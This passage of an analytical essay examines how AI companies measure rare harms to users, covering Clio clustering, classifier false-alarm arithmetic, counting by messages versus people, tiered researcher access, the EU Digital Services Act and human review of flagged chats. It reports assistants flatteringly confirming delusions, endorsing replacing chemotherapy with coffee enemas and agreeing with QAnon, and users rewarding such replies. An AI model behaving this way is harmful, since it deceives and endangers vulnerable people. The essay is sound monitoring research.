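Clustering the conversations that pass the filter also shows what the classifier is picking up, which the totals alone would not. The authority scale was supposed to find people who submit to the assistant, but when Sharma and colleagues clustered the results, the second most common type was the reverse, people who made the assistant call them "Master". One of the action distortion clusters consisted of about 50 conversations in which users asked for complete news articles to publish on social media. This may be a problem for their readers, but it hardly shows that the users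 are losing control of their lives.

Under the classifier's instructions, severity depends on how far the assistant distorts the user's picture of the world, taking the stakes into account, rather than on how badly the user may get hurt. In one example, rated moderate, an assistant repeatedly supports a cancer patient's decision to replace chemotherapy with coffee enemas and vitamin C. In another, rated mild, a user wants to stop antidepressants abruptly, and the assistant half-agrees that the drugs damage the brain. Fifty messages of agreement with QAnon, a conspiracy theory, are rated severe. An analyst who looked only at the severe cases might therefore never see the invented medication harm, even though the company had counted every conversation.

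### Ratings that reward the harm

Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on the assistant's scripts or moral verdicts, but above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

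This is the first evidence from real users that some people reward an assistant for harmful replies, which Williams and colleagues had to assume in their simulations. It doesn't show that training on ratings would have caused the replies, because the ratings cover whole conversations, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common.

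The ratings weaken the case for waiting for complaints, because a person who now believes their neighbours are spying on them, and thanks the assistant for confirming it, will not report a problem.

It is less clear how much of this is manipulation. Anthropic stresses that users sought these replies and rarely pushed back, and that Claude followed their lead instead of steering them. In the reality distortion clusters, flattering agreement was the most common mechanism and outright fabrication was rare. An assistant that flatters a person in a psychotic episode may well be exploiting a weakness, whether or not anyone designed it to, but a classifier that rates disempowerment potential doesn't separate that from ordinary agreeableness. To count manipulation, a company would have to give the classifier a different question.

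### How an average hides a subgroup

The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions varied a lot by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations. (A chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships at about 9.5%.) An overall rate mixes all of these. If topic or group $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of conversations and has a harm rate of $r_j$, the overall rate is

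$$R = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

so a change in a small group reaches the total only after multiplication by its small share.

Suppose a model update makes the assistant more compliant towards people who say they have nobody else to talk to. Their conversations are 0.5% of the total. The harm rate among them rises from 2% to 8%, while everyone else's stays at 2%. The overall rate rises by

$$0.005 \times (8\% - 2\%) = 0.03 \text{ percentage points}$$

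from 2.00% to 2.03%. If the company analyses a million conversations before the update and a million after, it should expect 20,000 harmful ones and then 20,300. Two samples of that size would often differ by that much by chance, and the 95% range for the difference is about ±390. A dashboard would show a flat line.

Each of the same samples would contain 5,000 conversations from isolated users, and the harmful ones among them would rise from 100 before the update to 400 after it, an obvious increase. For an 80% chance of detecting the change in the overall rate, the company would need about 3.4 million conversations from before the update and as many from after. To detect the change among isolated users, it would need about 200 of their conversations each time, the number in a general sample of 41,000.

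The company needs a classifier for the group as well as for the harm, and mistakes in sorting people make the result less accurate. If only half the conversations labelled as coming from isolated users really come from them, the measured rate goes from 2% to 5%, which would still be obvious. But dividing a count into ever smaller groups soon leaves counts that are below the minimum cluster size or too small to distinguish from the privacy noise.

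An analyst also has to guess the right group. Sharma and colleagues guessed well with the amplifying factors, since disempowerment potential rose mostly steadily with the severity of each one, and clearly so for vulnerability and dependence. But the model that mistreated people who liked red, in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, would have looked fine in all of these comparisons.

An average can also change because the mix of topics changes, even if nothing changes within any topic. In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. High-risk topics had also become more common, which alone would have raised the average, but Sharma and colleagues found that the rates within those topics had risen too. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute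 it to the models. Users may have become more willing to confide in an assistant, and fewer ratings may have been about plain mistakes because models made fewer of them.

### How well the classifiers were tested

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus matched 74.29% of the labels exactly and came within one level of 96.29% of them.

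The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every label on the four-step scale except "severe". Sharma and colleagues included extra severe conversations in the test, since a random sample of 50 would almost certainly have contained none with severe reality distortion potential. The result is a reasonable test of whether Opus recognises severe cases, but it can't show how often Opus mistakenly rates an ordinary conversation as severe, and the 0.076% rate depends heavily on that.

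The researchers tested the screening stage separately, on 5,000 rated conversations. It discarded 12.07% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, though it was less likely to discard the worse cases. Because the test compares two models, it doesn't count harms that both missed. People would have to read conversations to estimate those. The screen discarded 11.7% of the cases with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If it discarded the same share of severe cases alone, the true rate of severe reality distortion would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%. False alarms could require a much larger correction.

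The classifiers for distortion that had actually happened were tested even less, because there were so few examples. For value judgments, Sharma and colleagues found no real cases to test the classifier on, and then found none among the 1.5 million conversations. They rightly warn against treating this as evidence that none exist, and the lack of testing is another reason for caution.

They are open about all this, and say that their method gives a broad understanding of the patterns and not precise rates.

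### False alarms when the harm is rare

Two numbers describe a classifier's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Suppose that a harm really occurs in 0.076% of conversations, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of a million conversations:

- 760 are harmful, and the classifier flags 684 of them and misses 76.
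- 999,240 are harmless, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 999.

The classifier flags 1,683 conversations, of which 684 are harmful, so about 41% of its flags are correct. Most flags are wrong even though it mislabels only one harmless conversation in a thousand, because there are over a thousand harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The general formula, with prevalence $p$, sensitivity $s$ and a false-alarm rate $a$ (one minus the specificity), is

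$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + a\,(1-p)}$$

The table shows how often a flag is right when the sensitivity is 90%.

| How common the harm is | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03%, as in the medication example | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| 0.076%, as with severe reality distortion potential | 6% | 41% | 87% |
| 8%, as with moderate or severe potential in relationship topics | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |

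The bottom row is another reason to count within the groups where a harm is common. A screening stage helps in the same way, because the main classifier can't flag conversations that never reach it. Sharma and colleagues suggest this but didn't measure it. The gain is probably smaller than simple arithmetic implies, since the conversations that pass the screen are the ones that most resemble the harm.

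A company that only wants the total can live with false alarms if it knows how many to expect. It can subtract them from the share of conversations flagged, $f$:

$$p = \frac{f - a}{s - a}$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.168%, more than twice the true rate, and the formula recovers the true rate of 0.076%. But this works only if the false-alarm rate, $a$, is known very precisely. If the company believed $a$ was 0.05% when it was really 0.1%, it would estimate that the harm occurs in 0.13% of conversations. If it believed $a$ was 0.15%, its estimate would be 0.02%. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, someone would have to check about 3,000 harmless conversations, far more than fifty, without finding one false alarm. To be equally confident that it is below 0.01%, they would have to check about 30,000.

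A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) illustrates the same trade-off with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations. How many to tolerate depends on how the flags are used. If they are only counted, the company can correct the total statistically. But if an employee opens each flagged conversation, 59% of the people whose conversations are opened would lose some privacy because of a mistake.

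False alarms that share a cause, such as novelists writing about delusional characters, will form their own cluster. The analyst can then recognise it and remove it from the count, as with the users who wanted to be called "Master". If the false alarms are scattered, the clusters formed after filtering will be vague but harmless.

### Messages, conversations or people

OpenAI's page, published on 27 October 2025, reports how often three kinds of sensitive conversation occur in ChatGPT, both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages.

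| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The last column combines a rate from 2025 with a later user count, the more than 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026). In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) did the same calculation for suicidal planning, still using the rate from the previous autumn. The rows can't be added together because some people show more than one sign.

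The share of users is between three and seven times the share of messages, although both describe the same service. A user counts if any of their messages in the week shows the sign, while most messages, even from people in a crisis, are about something else. The two columns are linked by

$$\text{share of messages} = \text{share of users} \times \frac{\text{messages with the sign per affected user}}{\text{messages per average user}}$$

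For psychosis and mania, the fraction on the right of the formula is one seventh. Assuming the average person sends 25 messages a week, which is not OpenAI's figure, an affected person sends between three and four that show signs of either condition. The formula doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI used a broader definition for messages than for people, counting implicit signs and thoughts of suicide as well as explicit signs of planning or intent.

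Signs of psychosis can be truthfully reported as appearing in 0.01% of messages or in 630,000 people a week, so a company that wanted to look good could choose the first figure and a critic the second. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both. For a harm that affects few people, the share of users seems the most informative measure, since it counts everyone once and doesn't shrink when they also send unrelated messages. But it doesn't measure how long or how badly each person is affected, and it depends on the period. The 0.15% in one week and the 0.15% in the next are partly different people, so the share over a year would be larger.

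Counting people also raises the rate of false alarms. If a classifier that reads single messages wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 25 messages a week has about a 0.25% chance of a false flag that week. That is more than the 0.15% that OpenAI reports for suicidal planning. A company can avoid this by having the classifier judge all of a person's messages together, or by requiring more than one flag, but the result then depends on which method it chooses. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, that its estimates may change materially, and that later figures may not be comparable.

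Sharma and colleagues counted conversations because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. Their roughly 1,140 conversations with severe reality distortion potential could come from 1,140 people or from a few hundred who returned repeatedly. Conversations also vary in length. NPR reported on a woman who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT for months, in exchanges that run to nearly 1,800 pages. If all of that was one conversation, it would count as much as a request for a recipe. If she began a new conversation each day, a classifier might rate every one mild even if the whole sequence was severe. Researchers would have to follow individuals to know how many people were involved and whether harm built up across their conversations.

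The unit of counting also matters in tests of the assistant's replies. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. But if each reply had an independent 1% chance of violating the policy, a conversation with 100 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one violation. Real failures probably cluster, so a smaller share of conversations would be affected, but those conversations would contain more violations on average.

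OpenAI's three signs describe the user's state or attachment, not whether ChatGPT did anything wrong. A person who mentions suicide may get a good answer and a helpline number. To count harm, a company has to look at the user's state and the quality of the reply together, and OpenAI has published only part of this. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in real conversations about psychosis and similar emergencies, and about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It doesn't give the rates before or after the update. If 1% of 1.35 million people a week got a reply that fell short, that would be 13,500 people.

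Clinicians also disagree about which replies to count. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether replies in these conversations were desirable, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If a classifier were trained to match one clinician, another would think it was wrong in about a quarter of cases. That much disagreement is tolerable when comparing two models, because it affects both, but it is far too much to determine whether a rare harm happens to three people in ten thousand or to six.

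## Different access for different people

A clinician who thinks a classifier has misjudged a reply would want to read the conversation. Clio doesn't allow that for research, even inside Anthropic. Removing the protections for everyone would expose users. With tiered access, a company can keep them for most readers and remove them for a few, who see more detailed output from the same conversations and have to follow stricter rules.

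### Four tiers

Anthropic's published rules amount to four tiers.

| Who | What they see | Do minimums apply? | Links to accounts? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Cluster names, descriptions and shares | Yes | No | Anthropic chooses what to publish |
| Outside researchers | The same, for questions they wrote | Yes | No | Researchers choose the questions, and Anthropic reviews the design and the output |
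| Anthropic's researchers | The same, with larger samples and repeated runs | Yes | No | The researchers, within Anthropic's legal and privacy rules |
| Authorised safety staff | Clusters of any size, with example conversations | No | Yes | Anthropic, under its own access rules |

Outside researchers got no finer detail than the public did, because Anthropic later published the exact output it had given them, but they chose the questions and saw the answers first. Anthropic's own researchers can reword a question and rerun a study for weeks, and they can draw bigger samples, such as the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed. But the minimums still apply to them, so if 11 people stop their medication on an assistant's advice, an Anthropic social scientist is no more likely to see that cluster than a member of the public is.

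Nearly all the extra detail is in the fourth tier.

### Clio's safety mode

Damien Desfontaines's argument that Clio may not need such strong protection while its output stays inside the company is roughly the principle behind the version that Anthropic's safety staff use. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it differs from the research version:

- It keeps every cluster, however few conversations or accounts the cluster contains.
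- No auditor deletes clusters whose descriptions could identify someone.
- Staff can trace results back to individual accounts.
- Only a small number of authorised employees can see the results.

The safety mode also covers more kinds of traffic, including some conversations that reach Claude through the API, the interface that other businesses use to build Claude into their own products. The 2026 pilot and the study by Sharma and colleagues both excluded API conversations. A business that gives its website's assistant a hidden sales goal, like the airline in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, would normally use an API, so neither study could have found that kind of exploitation in Claude's traffic. Even the safety mode excludes some accounts, such as trusted organisations whose agreements require Anthropic not to retain their data.

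Clio processes raw conversations inside a restricted computing environment, and most employees see only the resulting clusters. Authorised staff can work inside the environment and use a feature called "traces" to go from a cluster to representative conversations.

Safety staff read conversations only after narrowing the search. Before the 2024 US election, a model picked out conversations about politics and voting, and Clio clustered them. Staff looked through the clusters and marked some for closer attention, which often meant running Clio again on a narrower set. They then read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts where they thought it justified. At each step, they saw more detail about fewer people, so this tier of access has smaller tiers within it. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone.

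In the medication example, the safety mode would keep a cluster of 30 conversations from 11 people. It would also keep the lonely user's 60 conversations from a single account. Sharma and colleagues could count only conversations, but someone with access to account links could also count the people and see whether the harm built up from one conversation to the next.

But the safety mode only prevents suppression. If the clustering puts the 30 conversations in the family quarrels cluster, a safety analyst sees the same cluster as everyone else. The analyst would have to filter for the harm first, as Sharma and colleagues did, and then cluster the remaining conversations without a minimum cluster size. This combination should find small groups much better than either method alone, though nobody seems to have published results from using it on harms to users.

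Anthropic built the safety mode mainly to catch users who break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues say that it omits the minimums and the auditor so that staff can identify such accounts and act against them. They give three examples of abuse: the search-engine spam network, a group of accounts that used one elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and accounts that resold access to Claude. In all three, the account holder was the offender. But if the assistant talks a user out of taking their medication, the user has broken no rule, and the linked account belongs to the victim.

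So Anthropic's researchers study people like this but can't see small groups of them, while its safety staff can see small groups but mostly look for other kinds of people. The division isn't absolute, since Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen harms after it launched computer use. As standard practice, the company also passes clusters from research studies to its safeguards team when they show violations of its rules, but this helps only if the cluster was large enough to appear in the research output.

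### The pilot with outside researchers

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each chose its own topic and wrote its own questions. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

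The groups never ran the tool themselves, and the only conversations they could see were in WildChat, the public dataset. Each group submitted questions and settings, which Anthropic's researchers helped put into a form the tool could use. Anthropic then ran the questions on WildChat, and the groups could compare the answers with the conversations and revise once more. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final version on real conversations from April and May, and its staff checked every cluster by hand before handing over the results.

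| Group | Sample | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The percentages cover only open-ended clusters. The Oxford figure also excludes the facet that Anthropic withheld entirely because of its suspect wording, so the real share withheld was higher.

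The contracts let Anthropic review drafts for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its methods, and says that the findings and conclusions are the researchers' own. The researchers may publish results that are inconvenient for the company.

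Some of this process works better for studying common behaviour than rare harm. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories on Claude conversations. A question about people in crisis would be especially hard to test on WildChat, which probably contains few good examples. Researchers also learn what a question really measures by looking at the results, as Sharma and colleagues did with their authority scale. Anthropic's staff can fix the question and try again, but the outside groups couldn't, because another privacy review for each new dataset would have made their studies impractical.

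The Oxford study came closest to the subject of manipulation. It examined how people's feelings while using Claude relate to Claude's behaviour. In the early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. These results seem plausible, and for most people a warm assistant is probably fine. But a conversation in which Claude warmly confirms a user's belief that they are a prophet, and the user is happy, would fit the same pattern. Someone looking for harm would have to check whether what Claude said was true.

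### What 250,000 conversations can hold

The rates that Sharma and colleagues measured in December 2025 give a rough estimate of how many severe cases the pilot samples contained, assuming nothing important changed by spring. They apply only to the Stanford and Oxford samples, since METR studied coding, where this kind of harm is much rarer. At 1 in 1,300, for example, the expected number is 250,000 / 1,300, or about 192.

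| Severe potential for | Rate | Expected in 250,000 | 95% range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 192 | about 165 to 220 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | 119 | about 98 to 140 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 42 | about 29 to 54 |

These counts don't yet account for a minimum cluster size. All 192 reality distortion cases would probably meet the minimum if they landed in one cluster, but people come to believe false things in many different ways. Sharma and colleagues found 132 clusters among their 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. A sample of 250,000 is a sixth as large and would contain about 1,200 such conversations, so an average cluster would have only nine, fewer than even the 15 that the first Economic Index paper required. Using fewer clusters would help them reach the minimum, but each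 would then combine several patterns. With 24 clusters of 50, for example, an average cluster would combine five or six of the original ones, and people who believe they are prophets might be grouped with people who believe their relatives are spying on them.

The 42 action distortion cases would be harder still to see. If they split evenly among three clusters, each would have 14.

Mild cases would also outnumber severe ones. For each kind of distortion, Anthropic estimates that between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations have mild potential, or 3,600 to 5,000 in a sample of this size. There would be at least 18 mild cases for every severe case of reality distortion, and at least 85 for every severe case of action distortion. If a model wrote a summary from 50 answers, most of them would describe mild cases.

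Directed counting avoids most of these problems, but with so few cases it would miss many changes. METR had its sample drawn from a period that included the release of a new Claude model so that it could compare usage before and after. If Stanford or Oxford had done the same, with half the sample from before a release and half from after, each half would contain about 96 severe reality distortion cases and 21 severe action distortion cases. Those numbers would have to rise to about 126 and 36 after the release before the change clearly exceeded chance. A model update could therefore make severe action distortion 50% more common without the study detecting it.

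The company can fix this cheaply with larger samples. The pilot seems to have used mostly staff time, since Anthropic found it slow and resource-intensive. About six months passed between the start of the partnerships and the first published results, and two of the three groups were still writing up their studies. That pace is normal for academic research but too slow for catching a harm that begins with a bad update.

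### The company has the best view

One objection to this arrangement is that the people who can see a harm most clearly work for the company whose product caused it. Evidence that an assistant manipulates vulnerable people could lead to lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have competitive reasons not to release usage data, even when the public would benefit.

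Differences in access matter even if nobody hides anything, because people may never ask the awkward question, or may ask it once, get a vague answer and move on.

The pilot only partly answers the objection. Anthropic chose the groups partly because it already knew and trusted them. It ran the tool, checked the output, and had the final say on what to share. In the Stanford study, the clusters it altered or removed held about 10,700 conversations, more than 50 times the expected number of severe reality distortion cases. There is no reason to think Anthropic concealed any such cases, but the Stanford group had to trust Anthropic on that. Oxford had to do the same for the facet it never received. Withholding misleading results was probably right, but the company made that decision about a study of how its own product affects people's feelings.

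Anthropic has good reasons for limiting access, though. Users gave their conversations to Anthropic, not to a university, and each additional reader might recognise a neighbour or lose a laptop containing the data. Safety staff need conversations linked to accounts so they can act on those accounts, which outsiders couldn't do. Anthropic also says that unflattering findings, such as a large group of users wanting advice on cheating on their partners, don't count as a privacy harm. It published the study by Sharma and colleagues even though the findings were bad publicity. That suggests it isn't determined to bury bad news, although outsiders can't know what it has chosen not to publish.

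These are good reasons for letting very few people see raw conversations, but much weaker reasons for preventing outsiders from checking what those people find. Two modest changes would help without giving outsiders any transcripts. The company could publish noisy totals, like the 11 ± 3 in the medication example, for harms that only its safety staff can see. It could also let outside researchers write some of the questions that safety staff run without a minimum, and give the researchers only the totals. Outsiders would at least know that the questions had been asked, though they would still have to trust the company to run them honestly.

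### Secure research rooms

Statistics offices face a similar problem with tax and health records, and many use secure research rooms, where approved researchers work with detailed records on a computer system the office controls. Researchers can't copy anything out, and staff check their results before release.

In the pilot, Anthropic applied the minimums before the researchers saw anything. If researchers work in a secure room, the minimum can instead apply only to the results they take out. A researcher could find the 11 people who stopped their medication, check that the harm was real, identify what the conversations had in common, and then publish only that the assistant had caused this harm to fewer than 25 people in the sample. The published result would protect privacy about as well as Clio's and be far more informative.

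A stranger still reads what these people told an assistant and perhaps nobody else. A room like this makes leaks less likely but doesn't make the reading any less intrusive. It therefore makes most sense for a small set of conversations that a classifier has already flagged, and for researchers with verified credentials.

### Vetted researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, the company doesn't decide who gets access. Article 40(4) lets researchers apply for data that the largest services don't publish, to study "systemic risks" in the EU and how well the services reduce them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. It came into force on 29 October 2025, according to Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission.

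Researchers apply to a national regulator for access to data. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding, and can keep the data safe. They must also explain why they need the specific data they request. The regulator in the country where the service is established decides how they get access. It can require them to use a secure environment, run by the company or a third party, that no data leaves.

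The company can suggest conditions, ask for mediation, or ask for changes to a request, for instance because the data doesn't exist or is encrypted, but the regulator decides. The European Commission states that commercial considerations don't automatically justify refusal, although they may justify stricter security. The company can't restrict which analytical tools the researchers use, and it must supply documentation that explains the data.

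This differs from Anthropic's pilot in nearly every way relevant to the objection about the company's interests. Researchers don't need an existing relationship with the company, and the company doesn't have the final say on the data. The regulation lists individual users' engagement histories and the results of tests on new features among its examples of data researchers may request, and either would be valuable for studying manipulation. It sets no minimum group size, and the regulator weighs the sensitivity of the data case by case.

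*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains that applicants who want personal data must still comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR requires a formal impact assessment if the risk to people is likely to be high, as it would be for conversations about psychiatric medication. Researchers would also need one of the specific legal grounds for using health data. Coimisiún na Meán expects a high volume of applications because many large services have their European base in Ireland.

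### Does it cover AI assistants?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI assistant to fall under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. The service has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must assess risks including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, which seems to cover manipulation of people in a crisis. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* puts the maximum fine at 6% of global annual turnover.

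It isn't clear whether researchers will be able to study ordinary ChatGPT conversations under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. But somebody who confides in ChatGPT may never trigger a search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They think there is a case that the chat function counts as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question remains open.

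A second provision, Article 40(12), gives a wider group of researchers a right to publicly accessible data on a service. It will help very little here, because private conversations aren't publicly accessible.

A rare harm also may not count as systemic. Signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users would be easy to defend as a systemic risk, since that is hundreds of thousands of people worldwide. A pattern that affects 200 people might not qualify, however badly it affects them, and researchers would struggle to show in advance that it existed. They could sensibly apply to study a broad risk, such as the assistant's effect on people in acute crisis, and look for small groups within it.

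Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, is already using vetted access under the DSA to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. That research is about the effect on publishers, though, and doesn't require anyone to see what a vulnerable person typed. No equivalent study of ChatGPT can begin under these rules before January 2027. The designation doesn't cover Claude, so outside access to its usage data still depends on whether Anthropic chooses to grant it.

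## Human review of flagged conversations

While outside researchers wait for access, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already read some conversations. For safety purposes, they mostly read those flagged through a classifier, a cluster or a complaint. This review has no minimum group size, so a reviewer could find the lonely user from the earlier example if just one of that user's 60 conversations was flagged, even though those conversations could never meet an account minimum.

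### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of how it reviews flagged conversations. Automated systems look for signs of harm in what users write and how they behave. Trained reviewers then read the conversation, its context and any relevant pattern over time. They work in secure systems, have limited access to user information, and are bound by confidentiality. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review, or ban the user, who can appeal. If a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

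By default, Anthropic staff can't open a consumer's conversations unless the user shares them as feedback or designated safety staff need to read them to enforce the Usage Policy, the company's rules for users. For some organisations that use its most capable models, Anthropic also keeps a log of every access that reviewers can't alter, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

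Both companies treat self-harm differently from threats to others. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since added a feature that lets adults name one person to alert (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Anthropic shows the user a banner with helplines and has separate procedures for reports from users and third parties.

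| What the company detects | What happens first | Does a person read it? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: plans to harm others | Automated flag | Yes | Dismissal, ban, further investigation, report to the police |
| OpenAI: serious self-harm concern, adult with a trusted contact | ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact | Yes, ideally within an hour | A short notice to the contact, without the transcript |
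| OpenAI: acute distress in a teenager's linked account | Automated flag | Yes | A notice to the parents, without the transcript |
| Anthropic: suspected breach of its rules | Automated flag or suspicious cluster | Yes, if safety staff need to | Removal of the account |
| Anthropic: signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Helpline banner | Anthropic mentions no reading at this step | The user may contact a helpline |

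A company can accept more false alarms when a mistaken response does less harm. Anthropic's self-harm classifier also flags fiction about suicide. That is acceptable when the only result is a banner, which a novelist can ignore. The classifier would be a poor way to choose whose conversations to read, and a much worse way to choose whom to report.

Review can also fail after a person has read the conversation. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of someone who later carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company banned the account after reviewers looked at it, but did not tell the police because it found no credible and imminent planning. The Next Web (2026) reported that some of the roughly dozen employees involved had recommended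 telling the police and that leadership overruled them. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because a user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. Manipulation is likely to pose a similar problem. If reviewers need one clearly harmful message before they act, they will dismiss a conversation in which the assistant wore down someone's trust in their family over eighty mild messages.

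Outsiders can't tell how well the process works now. OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. A first safety report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. The report would be most useful if it included how many conversations staff read and how many they dismissed.

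### The abuse that Clio found

In each of the three abuse cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe, a suspicious cluster led authorised staff to read conversations and remove accounts:

- **Spam.** The accounts all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. A classifier that judged these harmless-looking requests one at a time would have had nothing to catch.
- **Explicit role-play.** Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content but generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation. It removed these because they were acting together.
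- **Resold access.** Heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to the sellers.

Simple text matching would have missed several of these groups. Clio caught them because it groups conversations by meaning, and because the abusers used many accounts or generated a lot of traffic. The 11 people in the medication example do neither, and they have no common prompt because they don't know each other.

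### Where the classifiers and the concern scores disagreed

Clio can also be used to check the classifiers that raise flags. Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average concern score, given by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the concern scores account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

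The disagreements are more useful than the correlation because they show what the classifiers got wrong. The classifiers flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain many personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also flagged ordinary questions about network security and about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Claude may have refused the request in a missed conversation, so a miss doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted.

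A 31% flag rate is less of a problem if people have several conversations. If each conversation has an independent 31% chance of being flagged, someone with five has an 84% chance of at least one flag. The chances probably aren't independent, though, because a classifier that misses one conversation is likely to miss similar ones.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a test for rare harm. Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as correct, so a harmful conversation that both the scoring model and the classifiers rated harmless would count as a success. They also compared averages for whole clusters, which would hide the 30 medication conversations whatever the classifiers did.

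### When the user has broken no rule

A review that looks for offenders can miss victims of manipulation even after their conversations are flagged, because the victims have broken no rule. A reviewer at OpenAI decides whether the flagged activity breaks the company's policies or suggests that the user may become violent. A reviewer who asked those two questions about one of the medication conversations would correctly answer no to both and could properly dismiss it.

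A complaint is unlikely too, given how well users rated such conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

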